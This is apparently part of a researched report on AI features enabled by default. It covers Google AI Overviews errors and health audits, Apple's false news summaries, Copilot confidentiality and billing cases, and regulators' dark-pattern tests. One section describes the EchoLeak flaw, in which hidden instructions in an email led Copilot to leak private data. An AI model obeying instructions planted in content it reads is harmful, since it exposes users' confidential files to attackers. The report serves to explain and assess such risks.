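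An unsupported claim may still be true, and the measured share of unsupported claims depends on the method. Oumi found that about a third of claims lacked support in their sources, while Xu and colleagues found 11.0%. One likely reason is that Oumi checked each claim against the passages Google had linked to, whereas Xu and colleagues used the full text of the cited pages. The two studies also used different questions. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the sources contradicted 2.7% of claims, and most of the other unsupported claims did not appear in the sources.

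None of these figures measure how many people are worse off because of AI Overviews. As The Decoder notes, the analysis did not test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary results, which also contain mistakes. For an estimate of the feature's effect, p should be the difference between the error rates with and without it. If 6% of people would have got a wrong answer without overviews, showing them on half of all searches would add about 9 million wrong answers an hour, not 26 million. If ordinary results misled more than 9%, overviews would reduce the number of wrong answers.

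The evidence on whether overviews or ordinary search results are more accurate is mixed. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the websites that overviews cited averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same pages. But overviews were not much more likely to report a source faithfully when it was credible. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people clicked through to other websites less often when they saw an overview. This gives them fewer chances to notice a mistake.

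The same kind of experiment could supply the missing comparison. Participants with and without overviews would look up the same questions, including some about health and money, and write down their conclusions. The difference between the two groups' rates of wrong conclusions would be a much better value for p than the 9%.

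## Recorded failures of AI features that were on by default

Individual cases show what the errors are and how a company learns about them, which an estimate such as 20 million wrong answers an hour does not. The best documented cases since 2024 involve false answers, false summaries, confidential email and a security flaw.

Not all of these features were strictly on by default. Apple's news summaries were optional when they went wrong, and employers had chosen to buy the version of Copilot with the security flaw. But each failure reached or exposed those who had not asked for the feature, such as employees, people who had emailed them, or a broadcaster whose logo appeared above a false headline.

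### False answers in Google Search

Google added AI Overviews to regular Search in May 2024. Within about two weeks, people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers, including a suggestion to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza and a serious reply to "How many rocks should I eat?"

Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post from the end of those two weeks, explains what went wrong. Before launch, Google had tried to provoke bad answers, run samples of typical searches and tested the feature on a share of real traffic, but it wrote that there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature." Practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and almost the only page on the subject was satire that a geological software company had republished on its website. The advice about glue came from a discussion forum. In a few other cases, the AI had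 misread a web page.

The answer about rocks was faithful to its source, so it would have passed a test of whether the cited page supports each claim. This is a reason to measure accuracy separately from support.

Google kept overviews on for everyone but made more than a dozen technical changes. It got better at detecting nonsensical questions, drew less on satire, and limited material from forums where it could mislead. It also stopped showing overviews for some kinds of searches where they had not been helpful, and added restrictions for health searches.

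In the same post, Google said it found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene content that Google found, not false answers in general. It also counts unique queries rather than searches, so a bad answer to a popular question counts once no matter how many people saw it. If one in 7 million overviews broke the policies today, and half of Google's 5 trillion searches a year produced an overview, there would still be about 1,000 violations a day.

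Google said that many of the screenshots of AI Overviews were fake, including those showing dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking during pregnancy and depression. Outsiders can't easily check a screenshot afterwards, because the same search can produce a different overview moments later.

The Guardian reported more serious errors in January 2026. It found several cases of misleading medical advice after health groups, charities and professionals raised concerns, according to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm*. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) describes an overview that wrongly advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Experts said patients should do the opposite, and that following the advice could make them less able to tolerate chemotherapy or surgery. Another overview listed normal ranges for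 liver blood tests without accounting for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so someone with serious liver disease might have concluded that they were healthy.

Nobody has established how long these answers had been appearing. Ten days after the report, Gregory (2026), in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*, reported that Google had removed some of them. Storyboard18 names two searches that no longer produced overviews, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* adds that slightly reworded versions could still produce one. Google told reporters that it does not comment on individual removals but acts when summaries lack context.

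In its 2024 post, Google wrote that it works on changes that help with many queries at once and doesn't simply "fix" queries one by one. The removals of January 2026 look like fixes to single queries. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) found that Google had removed the overviews only for specific phrases, not for health searches as a whole. Google may have made broader changes that it hasn't described.

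### Two audits of health answers

Journalists look for bad answers, so their examples can't show how common such answers are. An audit instead grades every answer to a fixed set of questions.

For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) took 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy from a public log of Bing searches and ran them on Google. An AI Overview appeared for 84% of them. Grading by hand, the researchers judged 97% of the overviews relevant to the question but found a medical safeguard, such as a warning, in only 11%.

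On some pages, Google also showed a featured snippet, an older feature that displays an excerpt from a single website. When both appeared, they were inconsistent with each other 33% of the time. At least one of two conflicting answers is probably wrong or incomplete, but this figure doesn't show which. Only 7% of the snippets contained a safeguard, so Google was already giving parents direct answers without warnings before it used generative AI.

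A larger audit followed in September 2026. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Physicians had listed the points that a good answer to each question should include and the claims it should avoid. Because more than 41,000 of these items applied to the overviews, the researchers used an AI model, GPT-4.1, to do the grading. On a sample of 3,000 gradings, it agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with one another.

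An overview appeared for 96.4% of the questions, so the health restrictions that Google announced in 2024 did not stop overviews from appearing for this kind of question. For 2,065 of the overviews, physicians had named at least one specific claim that would be inaccurate or potentially harmful, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. About 460 of these overviews (22.2%) made such a claim, which is 13% of all the overviews graded.

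Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost, and incorrect statements for the other 11%. Overviews did better in emergencies. In 413 conversations where the person needed urgent care, 94.9% of overviews recommended it with appropriate urgency, but about 21 did not.

Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the overviews' cited statements, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Xu and colleagues had found only 11% of claims unsupported, but they used simpler questions and a different method of checking. Agnoli and colleagues also found that overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate than others, and that overviews without any sources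 scored about as well as those with them.

The HealthBench questions are long, with a median of 31 words, because they were written to test chatbots. The main results were similar when the researchers analyzed only shorter questions. More importantly, they did not grade the ordinary search results against the physicians' lists, so the 22.2% doesn't measure how much better or worse the AI made health searches. They compared only the sources. Overviews cited more commercial health publishers, while the top five ordinary results included more academic and government sources, but the differences in quality scores were small.

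### False answers about people and companies

A false answer can also harm the person or company it describes, who may never have used the feature. In June 2026, a German court ruled that Google was responsible for false statements in its AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). Days later, MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported that Google was contesting the ruling. By late October, two German courts were treating AI answers as the platform's own speech, according to Forrester's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026).

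Forrester describes a kind of error that is especially hard for readers to detect, in which the AI merges accurate facts about different people or businesses into one false account. A reader who follows a link may find the fact that the overview mentioned and not realize that it concerns someone else with a similar name. The person described is much more likely to notice, but only if they search for themselves or hear about the answer from someone else.

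In *Affidarsi ai risultati dell'IA per le ricerche su Google*, from the fact-checking site Facta, Toniolo (2026) reviews research and investigations and concludes that AI overviews sometimes lend credibility to conspiracy theories that fact-checkers refuted long ago. Like the Guardian's examples, this evidence shows that such answers occur but not how often.

### Apple's news summaries

Apple Intelligence can condense several notifications on an iPhone into one line. In December 2024, it wrongly summarized a BBC alert as saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. The false headline appeared under the BBC's logo.

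The BBC complained to Apple that month. Willison (2024) noted that a reader, Ken Schwencke, had also caught the feature turning a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu into "Netanyahu arrested." Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) describes more errors in January. One alert named Luke Littler as world darts champion before the final had taken place, and a second falsely announced that Rafael Nadal, the tennis player, was gay.

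Apple did not respond until January, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Apple first promised an update that would label AI-written summaries. Publishers and press groups said this was not enough because labels would not correct false headlines. In mid-January, about a month after the first complaint, Apple suspended summaries for all news and entertainment apps. It kept them for other apps and put them in italics.

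The summaries were optional for iPhone owners and available only on the latest models, but the BBC had no say when readers saw a false summary of its accurate alert under its name. Apple suspended the news summaries in the same month that it began turning Apple Intelligence on through a system update. Without the suspension, many more people would soon have received false headlines from a feature they had not asked for.

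Apple may have had trouble finding these errors itself. Willison understood that a small AI model on the phone wrote the summaries. If so, Apple would not automatically have a central record of them, as Google can of its overviews, and would depend on people to report mistakes. Summaries of news alerts are unusually easy to check, because thousands of people receive the same alert and the publisher knows what it said. A bad summary of a relative's message may have only one reader, who may never learn that the summary was wrong.

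Reporters Without Borders said Apple should not bring the feature back "until there is zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. No test could establish zero risk, as the rule of three shows. A more practical approach is to compare the harm from errors with the benefit of saving a few words on a notification. For news, the benefit seems small, because journalists have already written a short headline.

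### Confidential email in Copilot

An AI may read something it should not without anything unusual appearing on the screen, whereas a false headline is at least visible to the reader.

Organizations that use Microsoft 365 can label emails and documents as confidential and set a rule that keeps Copilot from processing them. In early 2026, the rule failed for emails in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders. Copilot Chat, the chat version of the assistant, could use those labeled emails in its answers even though the organizations had explicitly prohibited it.

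Customers first reported the problem on January 21, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft blamed a code error in an advisory on February 3 and was distributing a fix by February 10, so the failure lasted at least 20 days. It may have lasted much longer, because it isn't clear whether the error had always been there or came with a later change. CPO Magazine reports that Microsoft had been gradually giving business customers access to Copilot Chat since September 2025.

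ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes Microsoft's defense that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren’t already authorized to see." The emails were the user's own, so in that respect the harm was limited. But an employer may let an employee read a contract and still label it confidential to keep an AI system from processing it. The employee might also ask Copilot for a summary of the week's work and forward it without noticing that part of it came from a confidential email.

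Office365ITPros, a site for administrators, tried a version of the planted-fact test by sending an email about an invented "Project Bunny," labeling it confidential and asking Copilot about the project. The fix was already in place, so Copilot withheld the content, but its reply mentioned a reference in sensitive internal correspondence. A user can therefore learn that a confidential message exists even when the rule works.

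The advisory describes a fault that affected two particular folders, rather than a rare error that comes up once in a million uses. A single test in Sent Items would probably have found it, but a million tests on the inbox would have missed it. Office365ITPros points out that confidential messages end up in Sent Items, so this should have been an easy place to check. Checking a list of places where a rule must hold is more useful for finding faults of this kind than testing a large random sample.

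### EchoLeak and untrusted messages

In 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot had a more dangerous flaw, known as EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes it as a critical vulnerability that let an outside attacker obtain sensitive data from a person's Copilot session without that person doing anything. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that hidden instructions in an email led Copilot's language model to reveal private information.

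Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. The researchers made the flaw public on June 11, and customers could not have known before then that their data had been at risk. Nobody has found evidence that criminals used the flaw.

The underlying problem comes from combining abilities that seem reasonable separately, such as reading a stranger's email and following a user's instructions. An ordinary email program displays the message, and a person decides whether to trust it. To summarize the message, an assistant has to process it with a language model, which receives both the stranger's words and the user's request as text. The model may treat the stranger's words as a request from the user and follow them.

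The damage this can do depends on what else the assistant can reach. If it can read only that email, an attacker has little to gain. If it can also search the user's files and past correspondence, the same mistake can expose years of private documents, and the attacker can obtain them if information can leave the organization through the assistant. An assistant that could read private files but never received messages from outside would also be safer than one that handled both.

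A default can create this combination for people who have never considered it. Someone who connects an AI tool to their mail and then to their files has two chances to think about the risk, while someone whose employer's software connects everything at once has none. Attackers also change how to estimate the risk, because the exposure formula assumes that failures occur by chance and an attacker can cause them deliberately. Once an attacker has a message that causes the failure, they can send it to everyone who has the feature. A feature that failed only once in 100 million ordinary uses could still fail nearly every time for someone who knew how to trigger the failure.

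*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* also shows how little outsiders can find out about such a case. Copilot may have failed to detect that the hidden instructions were hostile, or detected it and followed them anyway. These faults have different remedies, and to tell them apart, investigators would need documents such as Microsoft's records of Copilot's defenses and its changes to them.

### Whether people click through to the sources

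The BBC knew at once that its headline was wrong. But most people who read an AI answer searched because they didn't know the answer, so they can catch an error only by checking another source.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* describes what 900 US adults did after searching in March 2025. They had agreed to let an app record their browsing. Of their 68,879 different searches, 18% produced an AI summary.

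| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | Not applicable |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Google dismissed the study, saying it used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" that did not represent Search traffic, PPC Land reported. Pew did not see the original pages but repeated the searches in April to check whether they produced a summary, so it probably misclassified some visits. Random errors of this kind would tend to make visits with and without a summary look more alike, so they are unlikely to have created the difference.

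A stronger objection is that different questions lead to different behavior. Someone asking for the capital of Australia may not need to click on anything, with or without AI. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data, controlling for the length and form of each query and each person's habits. The differences remained, but the researchers note that their data still can't show that the summaries caused them.

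Agarwal and Sen ran an experiment that used an extension to hide Google's AI overviews from people chosen at random. For searches that would have produced an overview, people who used Google unchanged made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose overviews were hidden. Overviews also increased the number of searches that ended without any click by 34.5%, according to the researchers' later summary in ProMarket. The experiment found no difference in how long people stayed on the pages they visited or how often they left immediately, although Google had said in a 2024 post that people who click from an overview are more likely to stay.

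Clicking is only a rough measure of checking. People also click on links for other reasons, such as shopping, and they may reject an answer without clicking because it contradicts what they already know. Not checking can also be reasonable when the question is trivial and most answers are right, because checking every answer could take more time than the occasional mistake would waste. But this argument only works if people check more when an error would do more harm. A 2024 survey of pregnant women, which Hu and colleagues cite, suggests that many don't. More than 80% said that information they found online had a medium to very high influence on their decisions, but only 42% reported checking it with their doctors.

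### Whether people believe a wrong answer

In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) used deliberately wrong answers to study how people respond to them in a randomized trial with 261 participants. Each participant used a search page to answer one of three medical questions: whether antioxidants help with female infertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction helps with low back pain. According to reviews of the medical evidence, melatonin helps with jet lag, but the other two treatments don't help with the conditions in question.

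One group saw only ordinary search results. A second group also saw an AI overview, which the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer when someone asked the medical question directly. A third group saw the same overview along with a chatbot that coached them in judging sources without giving the answer.

| What participants saw | Answered correctly | Average confidence (1 to 7) | Opened at least one result |
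|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 65.9% | 5.33 | 85.2% |
| Results and a wrong AI answer | 43.2% | 5.27 | 64.2% |
| Results, a wrong AI answer and a coaching chatbot | 52.2% | 5.08 | 42.4% |

The wrong overview lowered the share of correct answers by almost 23 percentage points, and people were about as confident as before. Given the size of the groups, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 37 points. This gives a rough value for part of the harm term in the exposure formula. For every 100 people who see a wrong answer to a question of this kind, about 23 may come to believe something false that they otherwise would not have. This estimate doesn't cover how many of them would act on that belief.

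The first row shows that about a third of people without AI also got the answer wrong. Part of the reason is that web pages tend to say that treatments work. Snippets that said only "yes" were about twice as common as those that said only "no," and people strongly preferred to click on the "yes" snippets. Across all three groups, 89.4% were right about melatonin, which does help, while fewer than half were right about either of the two treatments that don't. An accurate overview might well have done better than ordinary results on those two questions, but the trial did not include one.

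Across the whole trial, 62% of the people who opened at least one result answered correctly, compared with 40% of those who opened none. Opening a result may have helped, but the trial did not randomly assign people to open results, so the difference may also be because more careful people were more likely to open them.

Advising people to check proved difficult. Participants with the chatbot spent about three minutes talking to it and then opened fewer results than anyone else. Bink and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have helped people resist the wrong answer, since their score did not differ significantly from the score of the group with ordinary results. But it was almost 14 points lower, and the trial was too small to show that the chatbot offset the wrong answer's effect. Some participants disliked being asked questions when they wanted an answer.

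The test was artificial. Participants received £1 for a task the researchers expected to take seven minutes, and they had no illness of their own to worry about. A patient deciding about a treatment would presumably take more care. But unlike most people searching at home, the participants knew they would have to answer a question at the end.

AI summaries can also influence people's views on questions with no single correct answer. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search pages on four publicly debated topics. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one that emphasized either benefits or harms to health. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to its position. The effect varied with their familiarity with the issue and their general trust in AI. Fact-checking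 may not help much here, because a one-sided summary can be accurate in every sentence.

### Failures that nobody reports

People outside the companies found, or at least first publicized, all of these failures. Social media users, a newspaper, a broadcaster, paying customers and security researchers each noticed a kind of error they were well placed to see. Nobody is as well placed to notice when Copilot leaves the most important sentence out of a summary of one person's letter. The documented cases therefore probably overrepresent errors that are funny, public or embarrassing to a large organization, relative to private, dull ones.

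The response times are similarly limited because they are counted from a report rather than from the first error. Google took about ten days to respond to the Guardian's article, and Apple took about a month to suspend its news summaries. Only the false overviews of 2024 have a clear starting point, because the feature had just launched to everyone.

The number of known incidents is also a poor basis for ranking products. AI Overviews reach billions of people, while Microsoft 365 Copilot has 15 million paid seats, according to Office365ITPros. A feature with more users will produce more errors and has more people to find them. A rival with few users could fail more often per use and never appear in the news. The known incidents also exclude products that a company held back before they could fail, such as the first version of Windows Recall.

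Most of the cases also lack a comparison with the same product before AI. Apple's summaries are the exception, because without them the phone would have shown the BBC's own headline, so each false summary was an error the feature added. The confidentiality fault is nearly as clear, since Outlook without Copilot would not have given the emails to an AI. For search, nobody knows what the patients with pancreatic cancer would have read instead.

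## When regulators call a default a dark pattern

Consumer regulators in Australia, Italy and the UK have all opened cases about Copilot's arrival in Microsoft 365. The cases concern whether Microsoft clearly told customers about the price rise that came with it, rather than anything Copilot wrote or read.

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, by hiding, misleading or obstructing. Preselecting an option also steers people, but a company can do it openly and make the option easy to change. The table lists the main legal tests. The last column gives what a regulator would still need to show if a company switched on a free AI feature, described it accurately and let people turn it off easily.

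| Rule | What a regulator or court must establish | What the default alone lacks |
|---|---|---|
| US FTC Act, deception | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice | A misleading impression |
| US FTC Act, unfairness | Substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | Injury, and a reason why people could not avoid it |
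| EU law, misleading practices | False, hidden or missing information likely to change the average consumer's decision | False or missing information |
| EU law, aggressive practices | Harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs freedom of choice | Pressure or obstruction |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | An online platform's interface deceives or manipulates users, or materially impairs free and informed decisions | Usually, an impaired decision; often the article doesn't apply at all |
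| Australian Consumer Law, misleading conduct | Conduct likely to mislead its audience, whether or not the company meant to | A misleading impression |
| UK law, unfair commercial practices | Broadly the same as the two EU tests for misleading and aggressive practices | False or missing information, pressure or obstruction |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | An AI system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behavior and are likely to cause significant harm | Manipulation by the AI itself, and significant harm |

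A free, honestly described default is not in itself a breach under any of these tests, but one that costs people money can be.

### Defaults that cost money

The EU's main law against unfair selling is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It sets general tests for misleading and aggressive practices, and lists practices that are always unfair. One of these is inertia selling, which means demanding payment for something the customer never asked for.

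In 2018 the Court of Justice applied that item to services already on when people bought a product. Two phone companies, Wind and Vodafone, had sold SIM cards in Italy with voicemail and internet access already active. The court held that this was inertia selling if the companies had not adequately told buyers about the services and their cost. It doubted that the average buyer would know the services were there or have the technical skill to turn them off.

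This is probably the closest European precedent for an AI feature that is on by default, but it depended on a combination of three facts: the services were active, they cost money, and buyers did not know. A phone company that explained this clearly before the sale would have been in a much better position, even with the same default.

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive separately entitles people to a refund if a company infers their agreement to an extra payment from a preselected option. A company can make this rule hard to apply by including the price of the AI in a subscription, because the customer then sees one price for the whole plan and has no box to untick. A regulator then has to rely on the general tests.

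### The Australian customer's path

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary in the Federal Court in October 2025. It alleges that Microsoft misled roughly 2.7 million people with auto-renewing Microsoft 365 Personal or Family plans. The ACCC gives the example of a customer who bought a Personal plan for A$109 on April 19, 2024.

On October 31, 2024, Microsoft added Copilot to the Australian plans and announced in a blog post that prices would rise at each subscriber's next renewal. On January 9, 2025, it emailed the customer that the plan was getting AI features and would cost A$159 from April 19. On April 13, it emailed again, repeating the new price and telling the customer to cancel at least two days before renewal to avoid it, which left four days to cancel. The customer did nothing, and on April 19 Microsoft renewed the plan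 at A$159.

Microsoft also offered a plan called Personal Classic, which had everything in the old plan, without Copilot, for the old price of A$109. According to the ACCC, neither the emails nor the blog post mentioned it. Someone who read both emails would have seen only the choice to pay for Copilot or give up Word, Excel and Outlook. To find Personal Classic, the customer had to open the subscriptions section of their Microsoft account, press "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page.

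The price rose by about 45% for the Personal plan and 29% for the Family plan, which went from A$139 to A$179. If all 2.7 million people had paid the annual increase once, the total would have been between A$108 million and A$135 million. The harm is presumably smaller, since some of them wanted Copilot and would have paid for it.

The court will have to decide what the emails and the blog post conveyed to an ordinary subscriber. The ACCC argues that they gave the impression that subscribers could only accept the more expensive plan or cancel. It also alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid the Classic plans to get more people onto the plans with Copilot. The ACCC doesn't need to prove intent to show that the messages were misleading, though intent could increase the penalty.

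Microsoft might answer that no company has to advertise every offer for customers who are leaving. Phone companies, for example, often reserve a better price for customers who threaten to leave. The comparison is imperfect because Classic was essentially the plan the customer already had. An email that leaves people believing they can't keep their own plan is harder to defend than one that doesn't mention a discount.

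Microsoft renewed subscribers on the more expensive plan by default, so everyone who misunderstood the emails or never opened them paid more. If it had renewed subscribers on Classic and invited them to upgrade, those people would not have paid more, even with the same unclear emails.

Microsoft first said it was reviewing the claim, according to iTnews' *ACCC accuses Microsoft of misleading 2.7 million Australians over M365 fees*. Ten days after the lawsuit began, it emailed subscribers to apologise and offer refunds. Dudley-Nicholson, in *Microsoft offers refunds to 3 million Australians after AI subscription confusion*, reports that the company admitted its pricing and plans had been unclear and had fallen short of its standards. iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* presents the offer as an attempt to limit the damage from the lawsuit.

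Microsoft's apology does not establish that it broke the law, and in August 2026 *CMA launches consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions*, a briefing from the British law firm TLT, still described the Australian claims as allegations in court proceedings. The ACCC wants penalties, compensation for customers, and court orders against the conduct. The maximum penalty for each breach is the greater of A$50 million and three times the benefit the company gained. If the court can't work out the benefit, it can replace the second figure with 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach.

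Customers' complaints were critical to the case. The ACCC drew on many consumer reports and on Reddit discussions, and it learned of the Classic plan behind the cancellation button mainly from customers. A price rise is much easier to notice than a faulty summary, because it appears on a bank statement and anyone can compare the new price with last year's.

### Italy and the United Kingdom

The Italian Competition Authority (2026), which also enforces consumer law, opened its case on June 26, 2026. It suspects that Microsoft gave consumers the information in fragments and did not make it sufficiently clear that Copilot and another AI tool, Designer, were now part of the subscription. This concern differs somewhat from the Australian ones, since the first email in the Australian example did tell the customer about the AI features.

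The Italian Competition Authority also objects to the default. Microsoft apparently moved consumers to a more expensive plan unless they used their right to withdraw, and the authority thinks the way Microsoft communicated this may be an aggressive practice. Of the three cases, this one comes closest to treating a default as wrong in itself, but the authority also relies on the price and the unclear information, and probably needs to. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in another of the authority's cases, involving the lender Compass Banca, that offering a loan together with unrelated insurance is not aggressive in all circumstances. The authority will therefore have to show how Microsoft's particular messages and renewal terms restricted people's choice.

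Microsoft said it was "committed to complying with Italian consumer law" and would cooperate, according to Reuters' *Italy regulator probes Microsoft over 'Microsoft 365' price hike*. The authority has made no finding of a breach, and TLT listed the investigation as ongoing in August.

Slaughter and May explain that from January 2025 Microsoft gave existing British home subscribers Copilot free for the rest of the period they had paid for. At renewal, it moved them to a more expensive plan unless they chose another or cancelled. The Next Web's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* gives the annual price of a Personal plan as £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 for Classic, which existing customers could choose for a limited time.

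For the customer, this worked much like a free trial that turns into a paid subscription, except that nobody had asked for the trial. One advantage over the emails alone was that people could use Copilot for months before paying for it. But Microsoft's subscribers kept Copilot, at the higher price, if they did nothing, whereas the people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment who tried Bing for two weeks then had to choose a search engine.

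The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its investigation on July 27, 2026 and announced it two days later. According to the CMA's *Microsoft* (2026), the investigation covers what Microsoft told customers before they renewed, including the price difference between the plans. The regulator is gathering evidence until December and plans an update by the end of 2026. It says that "no finding has been made." The Next Web reports that the announcement contained no comment from Microsoft.

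Accounts of the possible penalty differ. Slaughter and May say the CMA can now impose fines of up to 10% of global turnover under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, while The Next Web says the case rests on older consumer law. They differ probably in part because the act's consumer rules took effect in April 2025, about three months after Microsoft began adding Copilot. The CMA's case page also refers to a part of the Enterprise Act 2002 under which the CMA has to ask a court for an order. A fine imposed directly by the CMA is therefore possible but far from certain.

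British law took its tests for misleading and aggressive practices from the EU directive, and it too is stricter about paid extras. TLT has reported that the regulator fined Marks Electrical, a retailer, for automatically opting customers in to additional charges. Specific rules for subscriptions should follow in spring 2027. The regulator is also investigating Microsoft's market power in business software, which is a matter for competition law.

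### Joining and leaving Amazon Prime

In September 2025, a month before the Australian lawsuit, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle an FTC case about Prime, its paid membership. Of that, $1 billion was a civil penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds to an estimated 35 million people.

The FTC alleged that Amazon had made Prime too easy to join and too hard to cancel. Shoppers could enroll with a click or two while paying for something else, and some did not realize they had started a renewing subscription. The cancellation process, which Amazon's staff called Iliad after Homer's long poem, took members through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options.

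Amazon settled without admitting wrongdoing, so most of this remains an allegation. But about a week before the settlement, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken a US law on online subscriptions by collecting people's billing details before disclosing Prime's terms.

Amazon now has to show a clear button for declining Prime and state the price and renewal terms before people join. It also has to let them cancel easily, by the same method they used to sign up.

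The ACCC alleges that Australian Microsoft 365 subscribers who wanted to keep Word had no reason to press "Cancel subscription," so they never saw the cheaper Classic plan on the next page. It doesn't allege that the subscription was hard to cancel, and easier cancellation would not have helped these subscribers. A strict rule against making offers to customers who are cancelling might even have prevented anyone from seeing Classic.

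The clear button for declining is a better model for Microsoft's case, because people see the alternative when they would otherwise agree. The equivalent in the January and April 2025 emails could have been one sentence offering the old plan at the old price, with a link.

If an AI feature is free and involves no subscription, the FTC has to rely on its general powers against deceptive and unfair practices. A default can be deceptive if its name or description hides what it does. In 2017, the television maker Vizio paid $2.2 million to settle claims by the FTC and the state of New Jersey that its sets had recorded what people watched, second by second, through a setting called Smart Interactivity. The setting was on by default, and Vizio described it as a source of program offers and suggestions. Vizio had also added the tracking to older sets with a software update.

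An AI assistant that arrived in an update and read more than its description suggested would raise much the same problem. A company could avoid this by describing the feature properly, without changing the default. Like the Amazon case, the Vizio case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the FTC's theory was right.

### Two EU bans with a narrow reach

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, looks like a better fit for AI defaults than these older consumer rules. It prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. That might cover a feature that people keep only because they never noticed it, even if the company hasn't lied.

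Article 25 applies to few of these products because it binds only online platforms, meaning services such as LinkedIn and YouTube that publish what their users post. It does not cover Word or Outlook. It probably does not cover Google Search either, because the act treats search engines as a separate category and the article mentions only platforms.

Even on a platform, Article 25 excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR covers. A LinkedIn pop-up that pushes members to pay for an AI tool falls under consumer law, and a setting that lets LinkedIn train on their posts falls under data protection law. This leaves little for Article 25 to cover. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls this a gap that lawmakers left deliberately.

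Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the distortion appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

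When Microsoft switches on Copilot in an update, Microsoft's designers influence the user before Copilot has done anything. Under the act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices are also not in themselves harmful manipulation. An assistant might breach Article 5 if it led people into a serious loss by falsely warning them that turning it off would expose their bank account, because the AI itself would then be manipulating them.

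Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) argue in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* that generative AI shifts deception from visible tricks, such as a hidden button, to default settings, automated suggestions and ordinary conversation. They think the law may therefore focus on the wrong things. They propose audits that follow people's interactions with an AI over time, because regulators who compare screenshots would miss this kind of deception.

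This position paper has no measurements of its own and concerns chatbots more than office software. It also concedes that assistance and deception can use the same means, which makes them hard to separate. For example, a friendly tone helps a nervous user and may also make a wrong answer more convincing. Still, the proposal would suit features that work in the background. Interviews or usage records could show whether people still don't know about the assistant a year after an update, which a screenshot taken on the day of the update can't.

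### The Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would close some of these gaps. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and keep the directive's tests for misleading and aggressive practices.

The draft is only a proposal, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text. The law firm Goodwin (2025) expected that the final law could enter into force by late 2027. The draft gives companies 12 months after that, so the law could apply from late 2028. *Digitalregeln*, a set of expert comments (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), cites a timeline that would make it fully binding by 2030 at the latest. A company choosing a default now can't rely on the draft, but many features it launches today will still be running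 when the law applies.

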